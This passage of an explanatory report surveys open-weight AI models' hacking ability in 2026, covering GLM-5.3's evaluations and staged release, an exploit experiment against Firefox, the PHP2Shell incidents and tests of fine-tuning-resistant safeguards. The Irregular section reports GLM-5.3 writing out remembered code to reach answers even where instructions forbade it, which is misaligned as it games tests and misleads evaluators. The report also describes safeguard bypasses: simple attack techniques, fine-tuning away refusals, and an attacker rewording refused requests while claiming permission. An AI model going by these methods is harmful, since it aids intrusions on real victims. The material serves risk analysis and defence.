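| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
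| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven out of ten. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, and the true figure could be below 1% or above 40%. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, but the simulated network, unlike a real one, had nobody to notice the failed attempts.

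UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone. K3's safeguards, like those of the earlier open models, did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to finish security checks and strengthen safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that day that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI believed no Chinese developer had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. Wagner was not a neutral source, because Concordia AI had written a risk framework with Z.ai.

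Until the weights came out, only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Z.ai said it would add more partners later and offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users through a trusted-access programme. It described several layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks.

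According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), Z.ai worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security companies and laboratories including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. In trials, they found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, among them Android, Windows and macOS. ChinaTechNews described more than 1,000 of the flaws as medium to high risk, while Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described them as high or critical.

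Z.ai also published scores comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations and that lacks Fable's hacking safeguards.

| Z.ai's tests | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming known flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: building exploits | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
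| The same, in six hours | 130 | 247 |

So GLM-5.3 was level with a two-month-old closed model at finding flaws, but clearly behind it at turning them into attacks. It also gained less from four extra hours, completing 24% more tasks, compared with 36% more for Mythos 5. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 were similar, with a longer lag on the long simulated attack than on the short tasks.

The announcement was a sales pitch as well as a warning. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an alternative to restricted products like Mythos and argued that small security teams and open-source developers needed such tools too. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote on X. It also offered to check selected open-source projects for flaws. Z.ai's shares had risen more than 2,000% between its January listing and late June, helped by enthusiasm for GLM-5.2. They fell 3.6% on the day of the GLM-5.3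 announcement, KrASIA reported.

After the two weeks, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use or modification. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, called Z.ai's restrictions temporary guardrails and contrasted them with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Organisations must register with those two companies to use the models best at exploiting flaws.

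### What two weeks can achieve

Z.ai conceded in its announcement that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public. Of the three layers of protection, only the refusal training came with the download, and trusted access could no longer keep the sensitive functions from anyone who had the weights.

The delay still helped people whose software the partners had examined. If a developer repairs a flaw before the weights come out, later users of GLM-5.3 cannot exploit it on any computer that has the update. Two weeks is less than the median of 32 days that Verizon reported for repairing internet-facing devices. But the partners must have started before 14 August, because Z.ai announced thousands of confirmed flaws that day. Their head start was therefore longer than the official delay.

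The two-week delay was small compared with the lag. If defenders have four months between a closed model and its open equivalent, another two weeks adds about an eighth to that time. Anthropic's selected partners had about two months with Mythos Preview.

A delay can also give outsiders time to test a model while the developer can still change its mind. Two governments published their results on Kimi K3 four days before the deadline for releasing its weights. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, roughly three weeks after the weights came out. Z.ai had announced the approximate release date in advance, which left little room to change the plan after a bad result. Waiting until independent testers had reported would have been a stronger safeguard than a fixed delay.

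Wagner saw the delay as evidence that Chinese companies were becoming more sophisticated in managing the risks of open weights. The delay also sets a precedent, because a company that has accepted that a model can be too dangerous to publish immediately will find it harder to argue later that such checks are unnecessary.

### Anthropic's tests

The most detailed criticism of the release came from Anthropic, a competitor. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reported the company's own tests. GLM-5.3 produced a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By this measure, an open model had matched one of April's large advances in less than five months, which answers part of the question AISI had left open.

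Headlines saying that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos were right only about Mythos Preview, the April 2026 model, which Anthropic had since replaced with the stronger Mythos 5. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits.

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. They concluded that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful protection against misuse and that this significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they acknowledged defenders could benefit too.

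The bypass rates apply to the model as Z.ai published it, but criminals can use modified versions. Copies that don't refuse requests were already circulating by the end of September, according to an AI-written summary of press coverage from the French news site Le Fil IA (2026). The summary also cites Anthropic's estimate that GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

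Anthropic has a commercial interest in these conclusions. It sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's cheaper ones, and the finding that an open release was careless supports its case for restricted access. It has a less obvious motive to exaggerate how close a cheap rival had come to one of its most exclusive products. CAISI, which doesn't sell models, also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that CAISI put the lag behind the leading American models at around four months.

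GLM-5.3 is also relevant to OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI had found that extra training in hacking added little to that model's ability, and inferred that outsiders were unlikely to do much better. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Baptista and Chen reported that the company credited the improvement to more training on top of that base model, using longer and more varied tasks. This training more than doubled the ExploitBench score in two months. Z.ai is a leading AI developer and few criminal groups could copy its work, but a state might. The result suggests that, at least with a strong base model, testing an altered version and finding it harmless is weaker evidence about what further training could produce than OpenAI hoped.

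### Irregular's scenarios and the remembered answers

In late October, the security company Irregular published tests of the publicly downloadable version of GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 simulated attacks, modelled on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. It used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, worked across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools.

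OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, so the scores can't be used to calculate how many months open models trail closed ones, but the difference is too large to come only from the choice of scenarios. Irregular first saw the same kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

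Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which made the planted flaw easier to spot by comparison. The instructions did not forbid this, but in another set of tests where they did, the model still repeatedly wrote out remembered code and used it to reach the right answer. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the code was already in the model's training data.

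The cheating makes the scores a poor guide to how well GLM-5.3 would find unknown flaws in software it has never seen. Irregular found that closed models use memory in the same way, so this does not necessarily distort comparisons between open and closed models. GLM-5.3 could still do harm, since many real attacks exploit old flaws that the victim has not repaired, and a good memory helps with those. The model's disobedience is a separate drawback for anyone using it, including criminals. AsiaOne reported that Z.ai had not immediately responded to a request for comment on Irregular's findings.

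### A score that rose from 0.61 to 8.34

Japan's AI Safety Institute showed how much a result can depend on the test equipment. On 2 October 2026, it reported that the ability to build advanced exploits had so far spread to open models only to a limited extent. It based this on GLM-5.2's average score of 2.80 out of 16 on ExploitBench, against 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. The institute then repeated the test with GLM-5.3, which scored 0.61.

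The institute was suspicious enough of this to read the logs. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never submitted an exploit to the scoring tool, which is the only way to earn points on ExploitBench. The program that passed messages to the model had also kept the model's reasoning in only 6.4% of the exchanges. The institute changed the settings to send the model's earlier reasoning back with each new message, keep new reasoning in the record, and explicitly switch on the reasoning mode. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34, while GLM-5.2, retested under the same conditions, rose only to 3.37.

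With the new settings, GLM-5.3 reached the highest exploit level in eight tasks and achieved arbitrary code execution in seven of them. Opus 4.8 reached the highest level in one task and GLM-5.2 in none. Running all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per task, and took 74 hours.

Four weeks after reporting that the spread was limited, the same institute found an open model well ahead of a recent closed one. The institute had changed all three settings at once, so it could not say which made the difference. If the testers had accepted the first result, they would have reported that GLM-5.3 was worse than its predecessor. The institute concluded that failure under one set of conditions does not prove that an open model lacks an ability, because users can change its tools and instructions.

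A high ExploitBench score is also limited evidence of real-world hacking ability. The exploits ran against V8 by itself, whereas a real browser has further defences, including a sandbox that an attacker who controls V8 would still have to escape. The flaws were also already public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen analyses of them, or even finished exploits, during training.

### Why the estimates differ

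Testers' scores for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench agree fairly well, excluding the faulty first run in Japan. Japan's institute found 52%, Z.ai 54% and CAISI 61%. CAISI's score would be expected to be higher because it gave the model three tries at each task, as an attacker could, and counted the best, while the Japanese testers gave it one.

The estimates of the lag agree less well.

| Source | Open model | What it measured | Lag |
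|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, reported by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading open models since January 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |

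The last two rows come from the research group Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch's index of hacking ability. At its launch in June, the index combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured how well a model builds exploits. GLM-5.3 trails Mythos 5 most in exploit building, according to Z.ai's own figures, so an index that favours exploit building should show a longer lag than one that gives more weight to finding flaws.

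Epoch AI and CAISI also disagree about whether open models are further behind in hacking than in other areas. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four in hacking. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months overall, but six to seven in hacking for GLM-5.3. The figures cover different models and periods, which may account for some of the disagreement. The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind in overall ability, while AISI found it five months behind on short hacking tasks.

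Release dates add some uncertainty. Mythos Preview reached selected organisations in April, but the public could not use a model of its class until June. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published the weights about two weeks later. The time between a closed and an open model can therefore vary by two months or more, depending on which dates are used. Major closed models also appear at irregular intervals, so a slightly higher score for an open model may match it with a much newer closed one.

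For planning, the range is more useful than any single figure. With a lag of four months, an open model would probably match Astra around the start of 2027. A lag of seven months would move that to the start of April. Both dates assume that developers of open models can repeat the latest advance as quickly as earlier ones. GLM-5.3's three scenarios out of 13, compared with Astra's nine out of ten, suggest they had a long way to go in October.

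None of these estimates measures what an ordinary attacker can use. For its ability tests, CAISI switched off the providers' filters on the closed models to find the most each model could do, but the public gets those models with the filters on. An attacker who cannot get past Fable 5's safeguards and has no access to Mythos gains nothing from those models being months ahead. For that attacker, the relevant comparison is between GLM-5.3 and a closed model with its safeguards on, and the open model may already be the better tool for some tasks.

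## The Firefox experiment and the October 2026 vulnerabilities: has the predicted harm arrived?

GLM-5.3 earned its high ExploitBench scores on one component of Chrome that testers ran by itself. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had set the model to attack complete browsers then in use. The model got in through flaws that the developers had fixed but whose fixes had not yet reached users.

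### The patch gap

When programmers repair a flaw in open-source software, they change code that anyone can read. Users get the repair later, once the developer has tested it and sent out an update. The time in between is called the patch gap. An attacker who notices the change can work out what was wrong with the old code and attack people who are still running it.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements until the update is out (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). This disguise used to give reasonable protection, because an expert needed a lot of time to find the one important change among many and build an exploit from it. A language model can read all the changes cheaply.

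The length of the gap matters more as attackers get faster. Suppose a fix becomes public a week before the update that contains it. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has five days to use it before the update comes out, while one who needs three weeks can use it only against people who install updates late.

### Six versions of Firefox

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's experiment on the six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. For each version, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and the information public on its release day. They told the model to look for fixes the version did not yet include, then left it to work alone for up to 48 hours.

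The model had to build a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the visitor opened the page. In a real attack, such a page could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

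In the most recent versions, Firefox's other protections still kept the model away from the file, so as well as reading the public fixes, it had to use a second flaw that nobody had published. Cornelißen reports that the model found this second flaw again by itself in every attempt. Epoch AI told Mozilla, which fixed the flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Whether GLM-5.3 could break into that version is unknown, but Ament and colleagues expect it to be considerably harder.

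The $1,000 figure leaves out most of what Epoch AI spent. The Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, so the six successful attacks account for about 6% of the total. A criminal would not need to recreate an earlier state of the browser offline, but would have to do some of the same trial and error. The first attack would therefore cost more than $1,000, and later ones might cost about that much.

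Epoch AI spent a similar sum on Chrome without success. The researchers do not take this as evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might have succeeded. They expected a stronger open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to arrive within days.

GLM-5.3 never refused, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, interfered. The researchers had presented the work as a security exercise but said that nothing else distinguished them from real attackers. They used the model through commercial services, whose providers could have monitored them, so the lack of response had less to do with open weights than with how little these providers checked.

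Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they can ship them, move fixes from test versions to the main release sooner, and avoid publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. The first is awkward for open-source projects, which rely on outsiders to review changes. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may still be too slow when an exploit takes two days. Cornelißen says the researchers are especially worried about routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months.

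### What people predicted in April

The experiment shows what careful researchers could do with an open model. Whether criminals would do the same was already in dispute when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who has long defended open models, collected several forecasts from that month. Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences "could be severe". The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers to gain access to unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software and said "it would be chaos".

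Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a milder forecast. It accepts that criminals will use open models for hacking and expects billions of dollars in damage, but argues that society does not need to prevent this in advance, because criminals do visible harm from the start and people can respond as it happens. The essay contrasts this with a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to act.

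Lambert had opposed the alarm from the beginning, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He did admit that attacks on computer systems were a more tangible danger than the biological risks people had feared from GPT-4. By early October he thought events had proved him right. GLM-5.3 had reached the same class as Mythos Preview, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had been accidentally released in April. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends.

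This argument has a gap because GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, not April, and by then defenders had been working with Mythos Preview for more than four months. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software during their head start. If that work made GLM-5.3 less dangerous, a quiet September is what supporters of restricting Mythos would have hoped for. But that quiet month cannot show what would have happened if criminals had obtained the model when no one had prepared.

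The forecasts on the other side are no easier to test. Anthropic said only that the consequences could be severe, and gave no date. Wiblin's and Mowshowitz's warnings concerned Mythos getting out, which did not happen. Events have clearly confirmed one part of Anthropic's forecast, that the ability to build advanced exploits would spread.

### Lambert's second thoughts

Lambert's article drew steady criticism, and a run of serious software flaws that some people called Black October followed. These included critical flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, and in GitLab, a service that programmers use to store and share code. On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it.

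He withdrew, or at least qualified, the word "fine". He now expected the software industry to go through an expensive and difficult change in how it works, and he gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He called Mowshowitz's forecast one of the more reasonable ones. He thought the chaos had so far affected only companies running large digital products.

Lambert conceded less in this revision than it may seem, because he had already predicted more incidents and still expected people to muddle through. But his forecast is now harder to test, since a costly year of emergency repairs would fit it as well as a quiet one. He also cited a major security incident at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, as a sign that the trouble was continuing, but warned that the industry had suffered thefts for so long that it was a poor place to look for the effects of AI.

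### PHP2Shell

The most alarming flaws of October were a pair in PHP known as PHP2Shell, which let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) reports that researchers had noticed several bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team from the security firm Calif built working exploits with the help of AI. The Next Web reported that the audits behind the discovery used models from OpenAI and Google.

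People using closed models found the flaws and reported them. This is evidence that AI can make old flaws dangerous, but not that open-weight models did so here.

The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months getting fixes to large web hosts before it published them on 21 October. The flaws mostly stayed secret until then, but Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October. Amazon also saw some exploitation before the announcement. Whittaker takes this as a sign that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

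Attempts to exploit the vulnerabilities multiplied once the fixes were public. Constantin (2026) reported a day later, in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said none had worked so far, although Japanese banks had taken services offline. The first confirmed successes were against decoys. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded attackers breaking into his decoys 35 times. Karimi had configured the decoys to be easy targets, so his results showed that the exploits could work, but not that they would work on ordinary servers.

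Other figures come from *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), the security company CrowdSec's analysis of traffic to its customers' servers, and from Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026). The figures differ enormously because they measure different things.

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, reported by Constantin | Attempts by 22 October | Millions |
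| A research laboratory in Delft, reported by SC Media UK | Requests to its decoys and sensors by 26 October | More than 50,000 |
| CrowdSec | Internet addresses sending attacks in the first five days | 1,187 |
| Karimi, reported by SC Media UK | Break-ins to decoys | 35 |
| Dream, reported by Greig | Compromised firewalls | 24 |
| GreyNoise, reported by Greig | Successful exploitations | At least 6 |

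The firewall break-ins are the most serious item. Dream, an Israeli security company, found that an attacker it believed to be Chinese had identified about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them down to 240 in four countries, and broken into 24. (Dream's own report counts 25 servers.) On 22 of the firewalls, the attacker only left a way to return later. The other two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and there the attacker took passwords and a directory of the organisation's users. Dream thought the attacker probably still had access.

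The attacks had real victims, but far fewer than people had feared. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that over 22.6 million exposed systems might have been vulnerable. Attackers had taken over Palo Alto Networks firewalls, but no sites running WordPress, the most common software for building websites with PHP.

The danger continued after October. On 23 November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path*, described another PHP flaw that opened much the same attack route. On 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had faced an emergency or overreacted.

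### Which models the attackers used

Nobody has shown publicly that any PHP2Shell attack needed an open model to succeed. The firewall case comes closest. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), Dream found that the attacker had installed Claude Code and an automated hacking platform that was set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them.

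The traces of Claude Code do not prove that Claude wrote anything, because Claude Code can work with other companies' models. DeepSeek and Kimi models have open weights, but the attacker may have used them through commercial services. Dream did not establish which model, if any, built the exploit. GLM-5.3 does not appear in the reports of Dream's findings.

Dream also cited the Chinese AI models, along with Chinese-language text and other Chinese tools, as reasons to attribute the campaign to China. The models are the weakest of these clues, because people everywhere use them.

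In another case, Unit 42 said on 23 October that attackers had used PHP2Shell to enter a European government agency, and that the layout of their commands there suggested they were using an AI agent. Two days later it withdrew part of the claim. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the company still believed there had been an attack but could not confirm that the attackers got in through PHP2Shell. The signs of an agent did not show which model it used.

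Investigators can identify the model an attacker used when the attacker is careless. In June 2026, Uren described such a case in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. A young man in Addis Ababa had broken into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and had left his working files, including his résumé, on a server he had hacked. His instructions were often vague, and Claude filled in what he did not know. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 objected once and Claude nine times. Each time, he reworded the request and insisted that he had permission.

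Uren argued that the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a personal machine, and that trying to keep such models from criminals was "an unwinnable battle". Nobody tested this comparison. If he is right, open models add little to this kind of crime, because criminals were already getting help from closed ones. Criminals who used open models would still avoid the provider's records and the chance of a ban, though neither had prevented these 14 break-ins.

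### Why there was not more harm

One explanation is that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Lambert pointed out that someone who copied the Firefox experiment would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. In the firewall campaign, PHP2Shell alone did not give the attacker full control. Zorz (2026) reports in *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* that the attacker combined it with a Linux flaw that had been public since May. The exploit also had to suit the particular firewall, and even then it worked on only a tenth of the chosen targets.

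This protection may weaken. GLM-5.3 found the missing second flaw in Firefox by itself, and the security company Trail of Bits says it has an unpublished PHP2Shell exploit that works on ordinary server configurations. If difficulty limited the harm, break-ins should rise soon after someone publishes a reliable exploit, and those by attackers with little skill should rise most.

Fast patching is another possible explanation. Whittaker credits the months of private coordination with protecting many servers, though he also thinks the world was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. Large web hosts had the fixes early, and the US government gave its agencies until 29 October to install them. But many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, and patching cannot explain why most of those seem to have escaped as well.

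Following the servers that nobody updated would separate these two explanations. If attackers break into many of them over the coming months while updated servers stay safe, patching prevented a good deal of harm in October. If the servers that weren't updated also remain mostly untouched, the flaws were too hard to use. A survey of web servers could measure this without anyone knowing which AI models the attackers had.

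It may also be too early to tell. When Lambert first called GLM-5.3 mostly harmless, its weights had been out for little more than a month, and criminals need time to learn a model, build tools around it and choose victims. On the 22 firewalls where the attacker left only a way back in, any damage could come long after the break-in. If delay is the explanation, incidents should increase several months after each major open release, with a similar delay each time. A single increase would prove little, since closed models are improving at the same time.

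The last possibility is that open models have already done considerable harm that no one has traced to them, because victims' records rarely identify the attacker's model. Such harm would still be hard to miss, since it should raise total losses, insurance claims and the number of break-ins. If these stay level, there is little hidden harm.

The number of known software flaws is a poor substitute for such figures. Lambert describes its growth as exponential and expects it to take a long time to level off, but criminals may have no use for many of the new flaws or may be unable to keep up with them. The share of flaws that attackers exploit matters as much as the total. If the total doubled and the share stayed the same, attackers would exploit twice as many.

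A rise of that kind would be closer to Lambert's acceleration than to Wiblin's disaster, but it would not show how much damage each flaw caused or what part open models played. To determine the role of open models, investigators would have to record which model was used whenever they can identify it, and report how often they cannot. To judge the marginal risk, they would also need to record whether a closed model had refused the attacker first.

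## Can safeguards be built into the weights? A test of 21 open models

GLM-5.3 never refused to attack Firefox, but refusals would not have protected the browser for long, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Developers of open models would therefore like a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. Researchers have tried two main approaches. One is to train a model so that fine-tuning cannot easily restore harmful behaviour. The other is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has little harmful knowledge to restore.

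### Making fine-tuning expensive

Refusal training leaves most of a model's underlying knowledge in place, so a little more training can bring it back into use. Tamper-resistant training tries to prevent this. The developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, measures how much harmful behaviour returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning restores less of it. A related method, unlearning, tries to erase or scramble the dangerous knowledge after the main training.

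Neither has lasted well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Rehearsal prepares a model only for attacks like those the developer rehearsed, and Casper and colleagues note that each method so far has covered a narrow range. They also found a large difference between what inventors and outsiders report. Papers on new defences often describe resistance to thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning or more, but outside testers have confirmed only several hundred steps. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights.)

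### The 21-model test

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) designed *TamperBench* to replace these scattered results with a common test. Their team, led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, altered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families in nine ways each. Seven of the alterations imitated an attacker, and two imitated an honest user fine-tuning a model for harmless work.

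Each altered model received two scores. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. The usefulness score came from 560 questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam in general knowledge and reasoning. For each combination of model and alteration, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings. They discarded any result that lowered the model's exam score by more than a tenth, then reported the remaining result with the highest harmfulness score.

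The limit on lost usefulness matters because heavy fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it would be little help to a criminal, even if it rarely refused. When the researchers ignored the limit and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, Qwen3-8B's exam score fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, all 21 models failed. At least one alteration raised each model's harmfulness score above 0.74, and the models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no added defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened safeguards, so a business could remove them by accident. A few trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave equally high scores.

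Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added defences. The two defences that did best were CRL, which changes how the model represents harmful requests internally, and TAR, which is a form of the rehearsal described above.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Exam score before alteration | Worst harmfulness after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | About 45% | 0.88 |
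| CRL | About 45% | 0.87 |
| TAR | About 18% | 0.76 |

CRL reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning but made almost no difference against an attacker. TAR made some difference against an attacker, but it cut the model's exam score by more than half. Answers in the wrong format account for 8 points of that loss, and wrong answers for the rest. Few developers would release a model so badly weakened, and few people would choose it over an ordinary one.

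The researchers themselves also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some worked against a weaker attacker. With fine-tuning limited to 64 steps and harmful examples making up 2% of the data, the Booster defence cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but it achieved little against a full-strength attack. Such defences may prevent accidents, but criminals have no reason to limit their fine-tuning in this way.

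The University of Waterloo's announcement of the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, makes the sample sound more current than it was. Each of the 21 models had at most about 8 billion weights, while GLM-5.2 has more than 90 times as many. The harmfulness score also covers harmful requests in general and does not measure whether an altered model could break into a computer system. Sirisha Rambhatla, a Waterloo professor on the team, called the results "sobering" but defended open models as essential to research and accountability.

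### Leaving material out of the training data

Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that rely on refusal. A model that never learned a subject is a different case, because an attacker has to teach it the subject from the beginning.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on all the available text and others on filtered text. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two warning terms, 8 to 9% of the total. A gentler version passed some of these documents to a program that judged what they were about. This extra check used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about the dangerous subject, and no better than chance in one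 question format. They did about as well on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge they had missed, training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered model, according to *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026). The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best existing defences.

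That is less impressive when measured in dollars. Each attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would have cost only $170 even at $5 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues expected getting suitable text to be the greater obstacle, and thought an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on it. The biology collection they used belongs to a set of research materials and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make.

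Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous material that someone supplies. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Adding a second defence after training prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

In 2025 the team thought this weakness had limited consequences, since anyone who could find the text could read it without a model's help. O'Brien changed his mind in autumn 2026. He wrote that he gets an enormous amount of help from AI agents that program for him, even though he knows how to program. He worried that his paper had made filtering look too good and that companies were treating it as a robust solution.

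Later experiments have produced stronger forms of filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. The largest filtered models learned medicine about as well as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 of the computing, and the effect grew with model size. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during training. For a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the missing knowledge as with filtering alone.

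Other attempts to filter training data have been less successful. Anthropic filtered the data for a medium-sized model and cut its score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. It is hard to establish why these attempts did less well because developers seldom publish how much data they removed.

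### Why hacking is harder to leave out

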